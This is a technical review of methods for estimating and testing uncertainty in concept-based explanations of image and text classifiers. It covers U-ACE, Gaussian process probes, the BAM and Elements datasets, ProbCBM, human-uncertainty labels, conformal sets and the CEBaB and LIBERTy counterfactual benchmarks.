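This experiment tests the stated uncertainty more directly than the paper's other controlled experiments, and U-ACE passed it. The result is compatible with the narrow interval for poorly encoded concepts in the table, because a colour classifier probably encodes red well, which would leave the prior for red wide. A harder test would use a concept that is missing from the probe images and that the layer does not encode.

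A non-significant difference is also easy to get, because any sufficiently wide interval produces one. The researchers report no interval coverage for this or any other experiment.

### Concept sets with too many or too few concepts

An analyst who doesn't know which concepts a model uses may test a long list of them, most of them irrelevant. Piratla and colleagues analyse this case for a linear model in which one concept matches the model's direction exactly, the others are perpendicular to it, and the estimated directions of the irrelevant concepts contain random errors. An ordinary linear fit gives the relevant concept a weight of 1 and each irrelevant concept a random weight around 0. If these random weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, each has a 0.977 probability of being below 1. The probability that the relevant concept ranks first is then 0.79 with 10 irrelevant concepts and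 0.32 with 50.

They show that U-ACE instead gives a weight of

$$v_k = \frac{u_k\cdot w}{\lVert u_k\rVert^2 + \lambda\sigma_k^2},$$

where $w$ is the model's direction, $u_k$ the concept's average direction and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance of its errors. This is zero for every irrelevant concept. However, the proof lets U-ACE work with the average directions $u_k$ while the ordinary fit has to use noisy ones. An ordinary fit on the average directions would also give irrelevant concepts a weight of exactly zero, as setting $\lambda = 0$ in the formula shows. The theorem therefore demonstrates the value of averaging out the noise, and doesn't show that the uncertainty-dependent prior helps.

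The corresponding experiment used a classifier of cars and planes. The concept set began with seven car parts, three plane concepts and two letters, and Piratla and colleagues then added up to 50 animal names. U-ACE still ranked the original twelve concepts highly with all 50 animals in the set. Two baselines, linear fits adapted from work on concept bottleneck models, did worse as the number of animals grew.

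This tests only ranking, so it would not reveal standard deviations that were all too small by the same factor. The researchers also did not establish that this small network uses headlights or landing gear. They got a similar result when they added fruit names to the colour experiment, but fruits are a doubtful choice of irrelevant concept because "strawberry" and "lime" have obvious colours.

A concept set can also leave out everything relevant. In the theoretical example, two concept directions are nearly identical and contain only small shares of the direction that determines the output. If the shares are 0.02 and 0.01, an ordinary fit gives weights of 99 and −98. These weights reproduce the output exactly because they cancel the part the two directions have in common and magnify the small remainder. But if an error raises the first share to 0.03, the weights become 49.5 and −48.5. U-ACE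 gives weights of about 0.01 and 0.005, or smaller if the directions are noisy.

The concept set for the colour classifier was "red or blue", "blue or red", "green or blue" and "blue or green". Each phrase covers one colour from each class. One baseline gave "red or blue" a weight of −75.4 and "blue or red" a weight of 21.9, although the two mean the same thing. The other baseline's weights lay between −1.9 and 1.6. U-ACE gave "red or blue" a weight of 0.1 and the other three phrases a weight of 0.

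The correct linear weight here is zero, because half of the images that fit "red or blue" belong to each class, and the same holds for "green or blue". Together, though, the two concepts determine the class in a way that a linear fit cannot express. Exactly one of them fits a red or green image, while both fit a blue image and neither fits a white one.

A concept whose true importance is known to be zero would be a good check on the intervals, but only the scores were published. The scores may not be on the same scale. If the comparison follows U-ACE's usual rule, its score of 0.1 is a mean divided by a standard deviation, whereas −75.4 is a plain weight. Under the same rule, a weight of −75.4 with a standard deviation of 754 would have a score of −0.1.

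### Ambiguity of known size

Researchers can easily make a concept's labels ambiguous to a chosen degree, but giving the concept a chosen importance is difficult. In *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) used controlled label ambiguity to test estimates of uncertainty about whether an input shows a concept, as judged from a layer's activations. Their method does not estimate the concept's effect on the model's output.

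GPP assigns each input a probability that its concept label is positive, and represents the uncertainty about that probability with a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. In the label-noise tests, the prior was Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. Each positive example adds 5 to the first parameter, and each negative example adds 5 to the second. A Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions, spreads this evidence to inputs with similar activations.

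Two inputs can both have an average probability of 0.5, one because the analyst lacks examples and the other because the concept itself is ambiguous. The first input is far from all examples and keeps the prior, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The second has a positive and a negative example right beside it, so its distribution is roughly Beta(5.1, 5.1), with a standard deviation of 0.15. Wang and colleagues report the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

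They tested GPP on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects in coloured rooms. For colour concepts, they randomly changed positive labels to negative at fixed rates, so that the true probability of a positive label was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They compared GPP with an ensemble of 100 linear classifiers, each trained on a random resample of the examples. GPP's probabilities correlated better with the true ones than the ensemble's did at every number of examples tested. When the true probability was 0.5, the ensemble gave values close to 0 or 1 with eight or more examples, while GPP's values centred on 0.5 once it had enough evidence.

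The ensemble's failure matters for TCAV, which also relies on retrained linear classifiers. When a layer has more units than there are examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the examples however they are labelled, even at random. Close agreement among retrained classifiers therefore does not necessarily mean that a concept is clear.

This is a real test of uncertainty because the researchers set the true probabilities. But correlation is a weak measure. A method that gave 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for the four true probabilities would correlate perfectly with them but be badly calibrated. To test uncertainty due to a lack of examples, Wang and colleagues checked whether GPP could tell ordinary images from random noise. It did about as well as the best specialised methods, but this too tests only whether the estimates are in the right order.

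### Planted and learned behaviour

All tests of importance on specially trained models assume that the model uses the correlation researchers planted in its data. Piratla and colleagues' experiment with tagged pictures shows why this assumption needs checking. They pasted a U or a Z in the corner of pictures of cars and planes. A car carried a Z with probability $p$ and otherwise a U, and for planes the probabilities were reversed. They trained three networks, with $p$ set to 0, 0.5 and 1. As $p$ rose, the importance of "U" for the class "car" should have fallen from positive through zero to negative. U-ACE and the other methods all showed this decline.

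A network that did not use the tags could have produced the same decline in a linear fit. The probe images had the same mix of tags as the training images, so with $p = 0$ the fit could assign the effect of a car's shape to the letter U, just as it assigned the effect of manes to stripes. Pictures of cars with a Z would show whether the network uses the tags, because only a network that does would tend to classify them as planes.

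The colour classifier might not use the planted concepts either. In standard digital images, pure red and pure green have a blue-channel value of zero, whereas blue and white have the maximum. A network could therefore separate the classes perfectly using the blue channel alone. It would treat a red image like a black one, so "red" would have no effect of its own, even though half of the training images in its class were red. Red and green would still be equally important, as expected, but both effects could be zero.

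Yeh and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues trained networks on captioned pictures, such as a cab with the word "cab" below it, and varied the noise in the picture and the caption. To check what each network had learned, Kim's team tested it with only the object or only the caption. If it did well with the object alone and poorly with the caption alone, they inferred that it depended on the object.

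In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) extended this idea to 100,000 images. Their dataset, BAM, combines ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, in every combination. They trained one network to recognise the objects and another to recognise the scenes. The object network was 91.1% accurate on the combined images, 93.1% with a grey background and 9.7% without the object, which is no better than chance. The scene network was 94.0% accurate on the combined images, 95.5% without the objects and 9.8% without the scenes. Objects therefore matter more to the first network than to the second, but nobody knows by how much on the scale of a TCAV score.

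A further series of ten scene networks shows the gap between planted and learned behaviour. Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The bamboo forest class had the dog in every network. The dog is a better clue to the scene when fewer classes share it, so its importance should decline steadily from the first network to the last.

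The observed decline was closer to a step. In the first six networks, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points, with no steady trend. In the last four, it changed accuracy by at most 2 points. The first network, for which a dog perfectly predicted a bamboo forest, still recognised 78% of the forests after the dog was removed. Using the planted correlation as the true importance would therefore have given the wrong reference for most of the networks.

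Yang and Kim used the measured drop in accuracy instead, and differences in TCAV scores followed it more closely than any other method's results. But they did not test uncertainty. They excluded uncertain results from the comparison by discarding TCAV scores with a p-value above 0.01, and they averaged the rest over layers. The series would suit such a test well. A good method's estimates should show near certainty that the dog matters more to the first network than to the tenth, and uncertainty about whether it matters more to the eighth or the ninth.

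*Explaining Explainability* criticises BAM because the real relationship between concepts and predictions is hard to establish in natural images. The paper's own dataset, Elements, consists of simple shapes with controlled properties such as colour, texture, size and position. The paper defines a class by the presence of a striped triangle and trains networks on several versions of the data. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In a second version, triangles were the only red shapes, and "red" also had a high score.

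The paper calls this score misleading, reasoning that the network probably did not use red because it recognised all 2,374 images with striped triangles among 5,000 test images. That result shows only that the network doesn't need red. A network that treated every striped red shape as a striped triangle would also have recognised all of them. It would fail on a striped red square, but the second version of the data contains none. The direction for "red" did become more similar to the direction for "triangle", which supports the paper's account, but the high score could also correctly describe a shortcut the network had learned. Until someone tests the network on striped red squares, nobody can tell whether a narrow interval around that score would be right.

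Elements gives firmer evidence against intervals based on a single layer. For the class of solid red squares, the TCAV score of "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, even though shape concepts were easy to detect at every layer. In 5.5% of the concept-class pairs in Elements, half the layers indicated a positive influence and half a negative one. If the target is a concept's effect on the model as a whole, at least one layer's result must have the wrong sign when the signs differ.

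Elements could also support a proper coverage test. It generates an image in 0.004 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for CLEVR, an older dataset of rendered objects. Researchers could train 200 networks on different rules, generate pairs of images that differ in one concept, and measure that concept's effect in each network. If the true coverage were 95%, one interval per network would let them estimate it with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

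Testing explanations on a network that has learned nothing may avoid the problem of a model learning something other than the behaviour planted in it. Yang and Kim cite a 2018 study in which Adebayo and others replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that the explanations from certain pixel-based methods looked identical before and after. An explanation that does not change when the weights are replaced cannot describe what the network learned.

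A concept can still have nonzero importance in a network with random weights, because the network's output may well change when, for example, stripes appear in an image. If the part of the network above the layer is linear and the CAV is stable, repeated runs would agree on a TCAV score of 0 or 1, and the t-test result would be significant. That result would be correct for this particular network, although stripes would raise and lower the output equally often across many random networks. An interval that excludes zero is therefore an error only if the analyst presents it as evidence of something the network learned in training.

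## Comparison with human concept labels

Researchers can control what a small network learns by pasting letters on its training images, but few people need an explanation of such a network. For an ordinary scene or bird classifier, researchers can use photographs in which people have labelled the visible concepts.

An analyst can compare human concept labels with a method's uncertainty about whether a concept is present. She can also predict the model's outputs from the labels and treat the fitted weights as a reference for importance scores. This second use requires much stronger assumptions, because the labels describe what a photograph shows, not how the model uses it.

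### Error rates as the true uncertainty

Piratla and colleagues tested U-ACE's estimates of presence on a ResNet-18 scene classifier with images from Pascal. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier to predict the human label from the layer's activations and measured its error rate on held-out images. They treated this error rate as the concept's true uncertainty, since a high rate suggests the layer does not encode the concept. They kept only the 215 of 720 concepts that had at least two positive examples.

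The error rates were compared with three uncertainty estimates. U-ACE uses the average error range of a concept's activations. Distribution fitting treats CLIP's score for each image as a normal variable whose mean and standard deviation are linear functions of the layer's activations. Repeated sampling recomputes the concept's direction 100 times with new seeds and data splits and takes the variance of the resulting activations.

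The table shows how similar each estimate was to the error rates over all 215 concepts, and how much the lists of the 10, 40 and 80 least uncertain concepts overlap. Overlap is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last row shows the results for lists in random order, a calculation that is not in the paper.

| Estimate | Cosine similarity | Top-10 overlap | Top-40 overlap | Top-80 overlap |
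|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-ACE | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Distribution fitting | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Repeated sampling | −0.13 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Random order | | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Two random lists of 80 concepts would share about 30, and this number would typically vary by about 3.4. The reference list shared 42 concepts with U-ACE's list, 38 with distribution fitting's and 28 with repeated sampling's, so U-ACE did clearly better than a random order and repeated sampling did no better. The top-10 result is weak evidence for any method, because an overlap of 0.11 means two shared concepts, and random top-10 lists share at least two in about 7% of cases.

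The cosine similarities don't fit the formula in the paper. Variances and error rates are never negative, so the cosine between two lists of them can't be −0.13. Even unrelated lists of positive numbers have a positive cosine, about 0.5 if each list's standard deviation equals its mean. Piratla and colleagues probably subtracted the averages first, which would make these figures correlations. A correlation of 0.36 over 215 concepts is about five standard errors above zero, but it accounts for only 13% of the variation in error rates. Correlations and overlaps don't depend on the scale of the error ranges, so the test doesn't measure calibration.

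The error rate is also a doubtful standard. Suppose a concept appears in 0.5% of the images. A classifier that always predicts "absent" has an error rate of 0.5%, so by this measure the concept would be among the best encoded. The paper describes its accuracy as macro-averaged, which may mean that the group of images with the concept and the group without it have equal weight. The same classifier would then have an error rate of 50%. But a concept with two positive examples may have only one in the test set, so its error rate on positives would be either 0 or 100%. A high error rate can therefore result from too few positive examples as well as from the layer not encoding the concept. Restricting the test to concepts with many positive examples would help to distinguish these causes.

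Repeated sampling probably did poorly because it measures only sampling error. If a layer does not encode a concept, a fit on thousands of images can still return nearly the same useless direction every time.

Piratla and colleagues offer only what they call anecdotal evidence for uncertainty about a single ambiguous image. They show the images that U-ACE and distribution fitting ranked as most and least uncertain for "cat", "bird", "sky" and "snow".

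### Labels for what a photograph shows

A better test would use the labels of individual images. If a method gives a probability of 0.7 to "red breast" in each of 200 photographs, about 140 should have that label. This works only if the labels describe what each photograph shows. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* that researchers normally give all images of a class the same concept labels to save work. A photograph can then have a label for a belly or tail that is out of view.

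Concept labels assigned to a whole species penalise justified uncertainty about individual images. Suppose a photograph shows a bird from behind, and its species has the label "red breast". A model that identifies the species from the head and gives "red breast" a probability of 0.95 gets a squared error of 0.0025, while a model that gives 0.5 because the breast is hidden gets 0.25.

Kim, Jung and colleagues wanted a bottleneck model that reports this kind of ambiguity. Their model, ProbCBM, represents each concept in an image by a normal distribution over points $z$, and learns one anchor point for "present", $z^+$, and one for "absent", $z^-$. It draws $N_s$ points from the distribution and computes

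$$P(c = 1 \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{n=1}^{N_s} s\Big(a\big(\lVert z_n - z^-\rVert - \lVert z_n - z^+\rVert\big)\Big),$$

where $a$ is a learned positive number and $s$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Points closer to "present" give higher probabilities. The model also reports an uncertainty for each concept, the geometric mean of the distribution's variances. An extra term in training keeps these variances from shrinking to zero.

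The main evidence for this uncertainty comes from hiding parts of images. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) summarises results on CUB and on AwA2, a collection of animal pictures, where uncertainty increased when relevant parts were hidden and higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy. These results support the ranking of the uncertainty estimates. Only the probability can be calibrated, because the size of an uncertainty estimate measures spread in a learned space and depends on the weight of the extra training term, so there is no observed frequency to compare it with.

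*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that ProbCBM often gives low uncertainty to visually unclear concepts. But the comparison may be unfair to ProbCBM, because it uses the product of the variances instead of their geometric mean and then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. In a 16-dimensional space, halving every variance halves the geometric mean but divides the product by 65,536. After rescaling, most images could therefore have uncertainty scores close to 0.

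### Asking people how sure they are

People can also give probabilities themselves. The original CUB annotators marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but nobody knows what probability they meant by "probably". *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) therefore asked 89 people for percentages. Each person rated the possible answers in all 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour, for two photographs. The resulting 4,984 sets of percentages form the dataset CUB-S.

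Collins and colleagues tested the annotators' calibration against the original labels averaged over each species, which they stress are "not definitive ground truth". Most annotators seemed reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly gave 0% to many rare options, such as purple. If an annotator is right about 90 such options and off by 30 percentage points on ten others, the average error is only 3 points.

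The annotators' probabilities were too close to 0% and 100%. Collins and colleagues suggest that people selected only a few options to save effort and rounded likely ones up to 100%. But species labels could produce the same pattern even with a perfect annotator. Suppose a blue wing is visible in 80 of 100 photographs of a species labelled "blue" and in 20 of 100 photographs of a species labelled "not blue". An annotator who always sees correctly answers 100% for the 100 photographs with a visible blue wing and 0% for the rest. According to the species labels, the wing is blue in only 80% of the photographs she gave 100% and in 20% of those she gave 0%, so she seems overconfident at both ends. Collins and colleagues also found real mistakes when they checked answers by hand, so the species labels probably explain only part of the pattern.

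Labels also depend on how many concepts annotators have to check. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants marked which concepts on a list appeared in a picture. They found 71.7% of the concepts that were in the picture when the list had 8 entries, but only 56.8% when it had 32. With a long concept set, a missing label may therefore mean that the annotator overlooked the concept.

### Guarantees for predicted concepts

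Some recent work replaces probabilities with sets of possible answers. In *conformal prediction*, an analyst sets aside labelled examples and scores how badly the model's prediction fits each true label. She finds the threshold that about 95% of these scores fall at or below, with a small correction for sample size. For a new image, her set includes every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the correct answer in at least 95% of cases, even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

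*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) aims to provide this guarantee for both concepts and classes, in models that combine concept predictions with logical rules. The paper notes that such models are often miscalibrated and that complete concept labels are seldom available. Without complete labels, an analyst can calibrate each concept on its own labelled images and combine the sets, but the permitted error rates then add up. To guarantee that all 112 bird attributes are correct in 90% of cases, she would have to limit each attribute's error rate to about 0.09%. She would then need at least 1,119 labelled images per attribute before the method could exclude any answer.

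The guarantee also holds only on average over images. Dogs are so rare in ADE20k that answering "no dog" for every image satisfies a 95% guarantee but misses every dog. Calibrating separately on images with and without dogs would prevent this, if there are enough images of each kind.

Other papers address uncertainty at different points in the bottleneck. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) uses the concept scores to build sets of possible classes, so its guarantee applies to the class. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) deals with uncertainty in concept labels written by language models. *ReCBM* (2026) uses each concept's uncertainty to control which concepts may pass on evidence and which need correction. None of these guarantees covers how much a concept matters to the output.

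### Calibrated presence, wrong importance

A method can give perfectly calibrated probabilities that a concept is present and still assign that concept the wrong importance. Suppose 100 of 200 probe images show grass, and dogs appear in 80 of these and in 20 of the others. A concept detector that reacts only to grass is perfectly calibrated if it gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 on images with grass and 0.2 on the others.

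Now suppose the explained model's class output is 5 when there is grass and 0 when there is not, and that dogs have no effect on it. There are three different answers to how important "dog" is:

- A linear fit to the detector's probabilities gives "dog" a weight of 5/0.6, or about 8.3.
- A fit to correct human labels gives a weight of 3, because the average output is 4 with a dog and 1 without.
- Adding a dog to a picture and changing nothing else has an effect of 0.

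A sharper detector would bring the weight closer to 3. To bring it to 0, the analyst would have to add "grass" to the concept set. Neither calibration nor a coverage guarantee for "dog" would reveal that "grass" is missing.

In a concept bottleneck model with a linear final step, an evaluator can read the weight of each concept score from the model without estimating it. But the score called "dog" may also contain information about grass, in which case its weight is not the effect of dogs.

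### A reference explanation from labels

The fit to correct labels, which gave 3 in this example, is the usual reference explanation. Piratla and colleagues call theirs "Oracle" and consider it closest to the ground truth because it uses human labels. They compute it with lasso, a linear fit whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Using labels removes errors in detecting the listed concepts but does not solve the problem of correlated concepts that nobody listed.

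They applied it to the same scene classifier, with 50 scenes, 730 concepts and two probe datasets. To compare the methods by rank, they replaced each score with the concept's rank divided by the number of concepts. They then averaged the absolute difference between a method's rank score and the reference's over the 20 concepts that ranked highest in the reference. O-CBM and Y-CBM are the two linear baselines from the controlled tests. The last column shows how much each method's scores changed between the datasets, averaged over concepts with nonzero importance.

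| Method | Distance, ADE20k | Distance, Pascal | Change between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-based reference | | | 0.41 |
| TCAV | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| O-CBM | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Y-CBM | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| U-ACE | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

A random ranking would have a distance of about 0.49. U-ACE's 0.09, the best result in the table, corresponds to an average difference of 66 places out of 730. Its advantage depends on the measure, though. Piratla and colleagues also report how often two concepts are in the opposite order from the reference, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking. With ADE20k, U-ACE scored 0.34 and TCAV 0.36. The gap was wider with Pascal, where U-ACE scored 0.32 and TCAV 0.46.

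On bird photographs, TCAV agreed with the reference more closely than U-ACE did. For the reference's top 20 of 112 attributes, TCAV's distance from the reference was 0.36 and U-ACE's was 0.39, while a random ranking's would be about 0.42. TCAV's own top 20 shared an average of 5.2 attributes with the reference's top 20, and U-ACE's shared 4.5, compared with 3.6 expected by chance.

The treatment of ties may also have affected the scene results. Piratla and colleagues ordered concepts with equal scores alphabetically, and both the reference and U-ACE set many weights to zero. Ramaswamy and colleagues' similar label-based explanation of a bedroom has only 14 positive weights. If a reference has 14 positive weights, the last six of its top 20 are the first zero-weight concepts in the alphabet. Any other explanation with few positive weights would also rank those six near the top, so the two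 would agree on them because of spelling. Breaking ties at random would prevent this.

For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much U-ACE gains from taking uncertainty into account. A standard Bayesian regression without U-ACE's prior had distances of 0.39 and 0.40, and Piratla and colleagues attribute the difference from U-ACE to the prior. But they describe this regression as practically the same as Y-CBM, which sets more weights to zero and had distances of 0.16 and 0.18. Sparsity could therefore account for much of U-ACE's improvement.

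### A reference that changes with the images

A more basic problem is that the reference computed from human labels itself changes by 0.41 between two sets of images, although the model stays the same. Two random orders of all the concepts would differ by 0.33 on average, and by almost 0.5 for concepts at the top of one list, so the reference changes about as much as unrelated rankings would.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room.

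Ramaswamy and colleagues also reset the scene classifier's final layer and retrained it on each probe dataset to reproduce the model's original predictions. The new layer matched only 63.7% of them with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. They interpret these figures as upper limits on how much of the model an explanation from each dataset can capture. But the original final layer is also linear and uses the same features, so some set of weights reproduces every prediction. The probe images were not enough to recover those weights, even with the model's own features in place of human labels. For a concept bottleneck model probed with bird photographs similar to its training data, the figure was 89.3%. Choosing probe images that resemble the training data, as Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend, should therefore help.

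Piratla and colleagues count both a small distance from the reference and a small change between datasets as successes for U-ACE. These goals conflict because the reference itself changes by 0.41 between the datasets, so a method that matched it exactly would too. If that change is an error, the reference is a poor standard of accuracy. If it correctly reflects how concepts occur together in each set of images, a method that changes less fails to capture some of that difference. A small distance therefore supports the claim that U-ACE can approximate a label-based fit without labels, but not a claim about the model's behaviour on images from elsewhere.

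### Would shrinkage be enough?

Shrinking every weight to a tenth of its size would also reduce the change between datasets to a tenth, without improving the explanation. Comparing ranks avoids this problem, because ranks stay the same when all weights shrink equally. When Piratla and colleagues strengthened O-CBM's penalty in two steps, the change in its ranks between datasets rose rather than fell, from 0.12 to 0.26 and then to 0.46. Its distance from the reference fell from 0.29 to 0.12 with ADE20k, and from 0.35 to 0.11 with Pascal. The tie rule may contribute to both trends, since a concept whose weight drops to zero moves to its alphabetical position.

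With the weakest penalty, O-CBM was more stable than U-ACE, which changed by 0.19, but it was also furthest from the reference. With the strongest penalty, O-CBM matched U-ACE's distance of 0.11 on Pascal but changed far more. U-ACE offers a better compromise than either setting, but it is unclear how much better, because the paper reports O-CBM's change as both 0.32 and 0.26, apparently for the same default setting.

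U-ACE shrinks some weights more than others, and this alone can stabilise a ranking, whether or not the ranking is correct. Suppose "grass" has a weight of 1.0 and "hoof" 1.2 in one dataset, and the reverse in the other. If U-ACE multiplies the "grass" weight by 0.9 and the "hoof" weight by 0.3 because "hoof" has a larger error range, "grass" ranks first in both datasets, by 0.90 to 0.36 and 1.08 to 0.30. To check whether the error ranges contribute information, researchers could shuffle them among the concepts, use the same shuffled ranges for both datasets, and see whether the shrinkage still reduces the change in ranking between datasets.

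None of these comparisons tests U-ACE's intervals. A simple test would be to divide the difference between a concept's weights from the two datasets by their combined standard deviation. If the intervals accounted for the choice of dataset, about 95% of these ratios would lie between −1.96 and 1.96. A much lower share would mean that the intervals do not account for it, even if the average change in rank is small.

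### Known spurious features

Labels can also record spurious features that a classifier is already suspected of using, such as a door in pictures of doormats. To evaluate explanations of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Piratla and colleagues took such features from Salient-ImageNet, whose annotators looked for irrelevant features that affect object recognition. They chose 40 classes and used 2,020 words from the annotators' notes as the concept set. A method succeeded on a class if it ranked at least one word for a known spurious feature near the top.

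| Method | Top 10 | Top 25 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-CBM | 14 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Y-CBM | 22 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| U-ACE | 25 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The classes had 4.5 accepted words on average, ranging from one for shovels ("snow") to eight for lollipops. Fifty random words would succeed on about four classes, so 36 classes is far above chance. However, some accepted words are doubtful examples of spurious features, such as "sea" and "ocean" for the class "seashore".

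The test measures only whether a method finds these features. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that they have only anecdotal evidence on how many of the other highly ranked words are wrong. The test also lacks a baseline that ignores the classifier. Snow appears in many pictures of dogsleds, so ranking words by how well CLIP matches them to those pictures might also put "snow" near the top. If this ranking also succeeded on most of the 40 classes, U-ACE's result would be weak evidence that the method had found what the classifier uses.

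## Testing the explanation by changing concepts in the input or the model

An explanation fitted to human labels can give a high weight to a concept that the model never uses. The model's own output is more direct evidence, and an analyst can compute it for any input, including altered ones. Suppose that, according to an explanation, good food raises a predicted restaurant rating by 1.5 stars, with an interval from 1.3 to 1.7. The analyst can rewrite some reviews to describe the food as bad and see how far the predicted rating falls.

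### Predicting the output from the concepts

*Completeness* measures how much of a model's predictive accuracy a whole concept set can recover, and measuring it does not require altered inputs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced ConceptSHAP, compute the activation of every concept for an input and set values below a threshold to zero. A small network $g$ turns the resulting concept scores $v_c(x)$ back into layer activations, and the upper part $h$ of the explained model turns these into a class prediction. The completeness of the set is

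$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{k} h_k(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{k} f_k(x)\big] - a_r},$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $f$ the unaltered model, $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, and $\sup_g$ means that $g$ is the best network available. For example, if the model is right on 90% of inputs from ten equally common classes, and the concept scores recover an accuracy of 70%, completeness is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

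The formula compares accuracies rather than individual predictions. If the model and the reconstruction are both 80% accurate, completeness is 1, but their predictions could differ on up to 40% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs.

A high value also doesn't validate the importance of any single concept. In the zebra network, stripes and upright manes always occur together in the probe images, so "stripes" alone reproduces every output, although stripes supply only 2% of the logit. Even meaningless directions can be complete, because as many random directions as the layer has units would determine its activations exactly, apart from the effect of the threshold. The formula also does not use the stated intervals. A low value is more informative because it indicates that the model uses something outside the concept set, which no interval around the listed concepts would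 reveal.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, measured concept effects with edited text. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that each edit changed only one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise). For example, a worker might have to describe the food as bad or remove all mention of it. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five other workers labelled each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits with a majority label, that label matched the editing goal.

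Two texts from the same original that differ in only one aspect label form a pair, and the dataset has about 9,800 such pairs. The measured effect for one pair is the difference in the explained model's output,

$$\widehat{\text{ICaCE}} = f(x^{C=c'}) - f(x^{C=c}),$$

where the concept $C$ has the value $c$ in one text and $c'$ in the other. The table shows average effects for a version of BERT trained to predict star ratings, next to the effects on human ratings.

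| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in BERT's rating | Change in human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but the effect of service was about 45% larger for BERT (1.42) than for people (0.98). An interval for BERT's behaviour should contain 1.42, even though 0.98 describes diners better.

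A simple baseline estimated the measured effects more accurately than almost all of the explanation methods tested, which included adapted versions of TCAV and ConceptSHAP. To estimate the effect of an edit, the baseline picks an unrelated review that has the aspect labels the edited text should have, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original.

TCAV's poor result is partly due to the experiment's design. The baseline received information about which change the editor had made, for instance from negative to positive food, and TCAV did not. TCAV also estimates a different quantity, the rate of change for a small step along the CAV. In the toy layer from earlier sections, with the CAV (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient (2, −1), suppose an edit moves the activations by (1, 0.5). This moves them a distance of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 along the CAV, so the sensitivity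 of 0.4 predicts a change of 0.4 in the output. The actual change is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, because the edit also moved the activations in other directions. An interval around 0.4 could be correct for the sensitivity and still be far from the measured effect.

CEBaB's error measure uses one estimate per pair and no interval. CEBaB reports standard deviations for the effects, such as 0.03 for food, but these measure variation between five copies of BERT trained with different random seeds. They don't show how precisely the edited reviews measure the effect in any one copy.

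### What else an edit changes

Many of the crowdworkers' edits were extensive. The distribution of normalised edit distances, where 0 means identical texts and 1 means completely different ones, peaked near 0.28 and 0.77. A worker who rewrites most of a review can keep the other aspect labels the same and still change its length, its tone or the reviewer's apparent age. The measured effect then includes the model's response to these changes. To estimate the size of that response, an analyst could have workers rewrite reviews just as heavily without changing any of the four aspects.

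In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace human editors with an explicit causal model that specifies how each concept depends on others. GPT-4o writes a text from the concept values this model produces. To produce the counterfactual text, they change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write again with the same background details and text structure. They also turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's choice of words. Their three datasets contain 1,317 pairs of interviews about workplace violence, 932 pairs of medical self-reports and 998 pairs of personal statements from job applicants.

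The two benchmarks define the effect of a concept differently. CEBaB's editors tried to keep everything else fixed, whereas in LIBERTy changing gender can also change education and work experience. Suppose a screening model adds 0.2 to an applicant's score for being a man and 0.5 for long experience, and in the causal model being a man makes long experience 40 percentage points more likely. Editing only the gender changes the score by 0.2. If the change also affects experience, it adds another 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on average, for a total effect of 0.4. An interval from 0.15 to 0.25 would contain the effect of gender alone but not the total effect.

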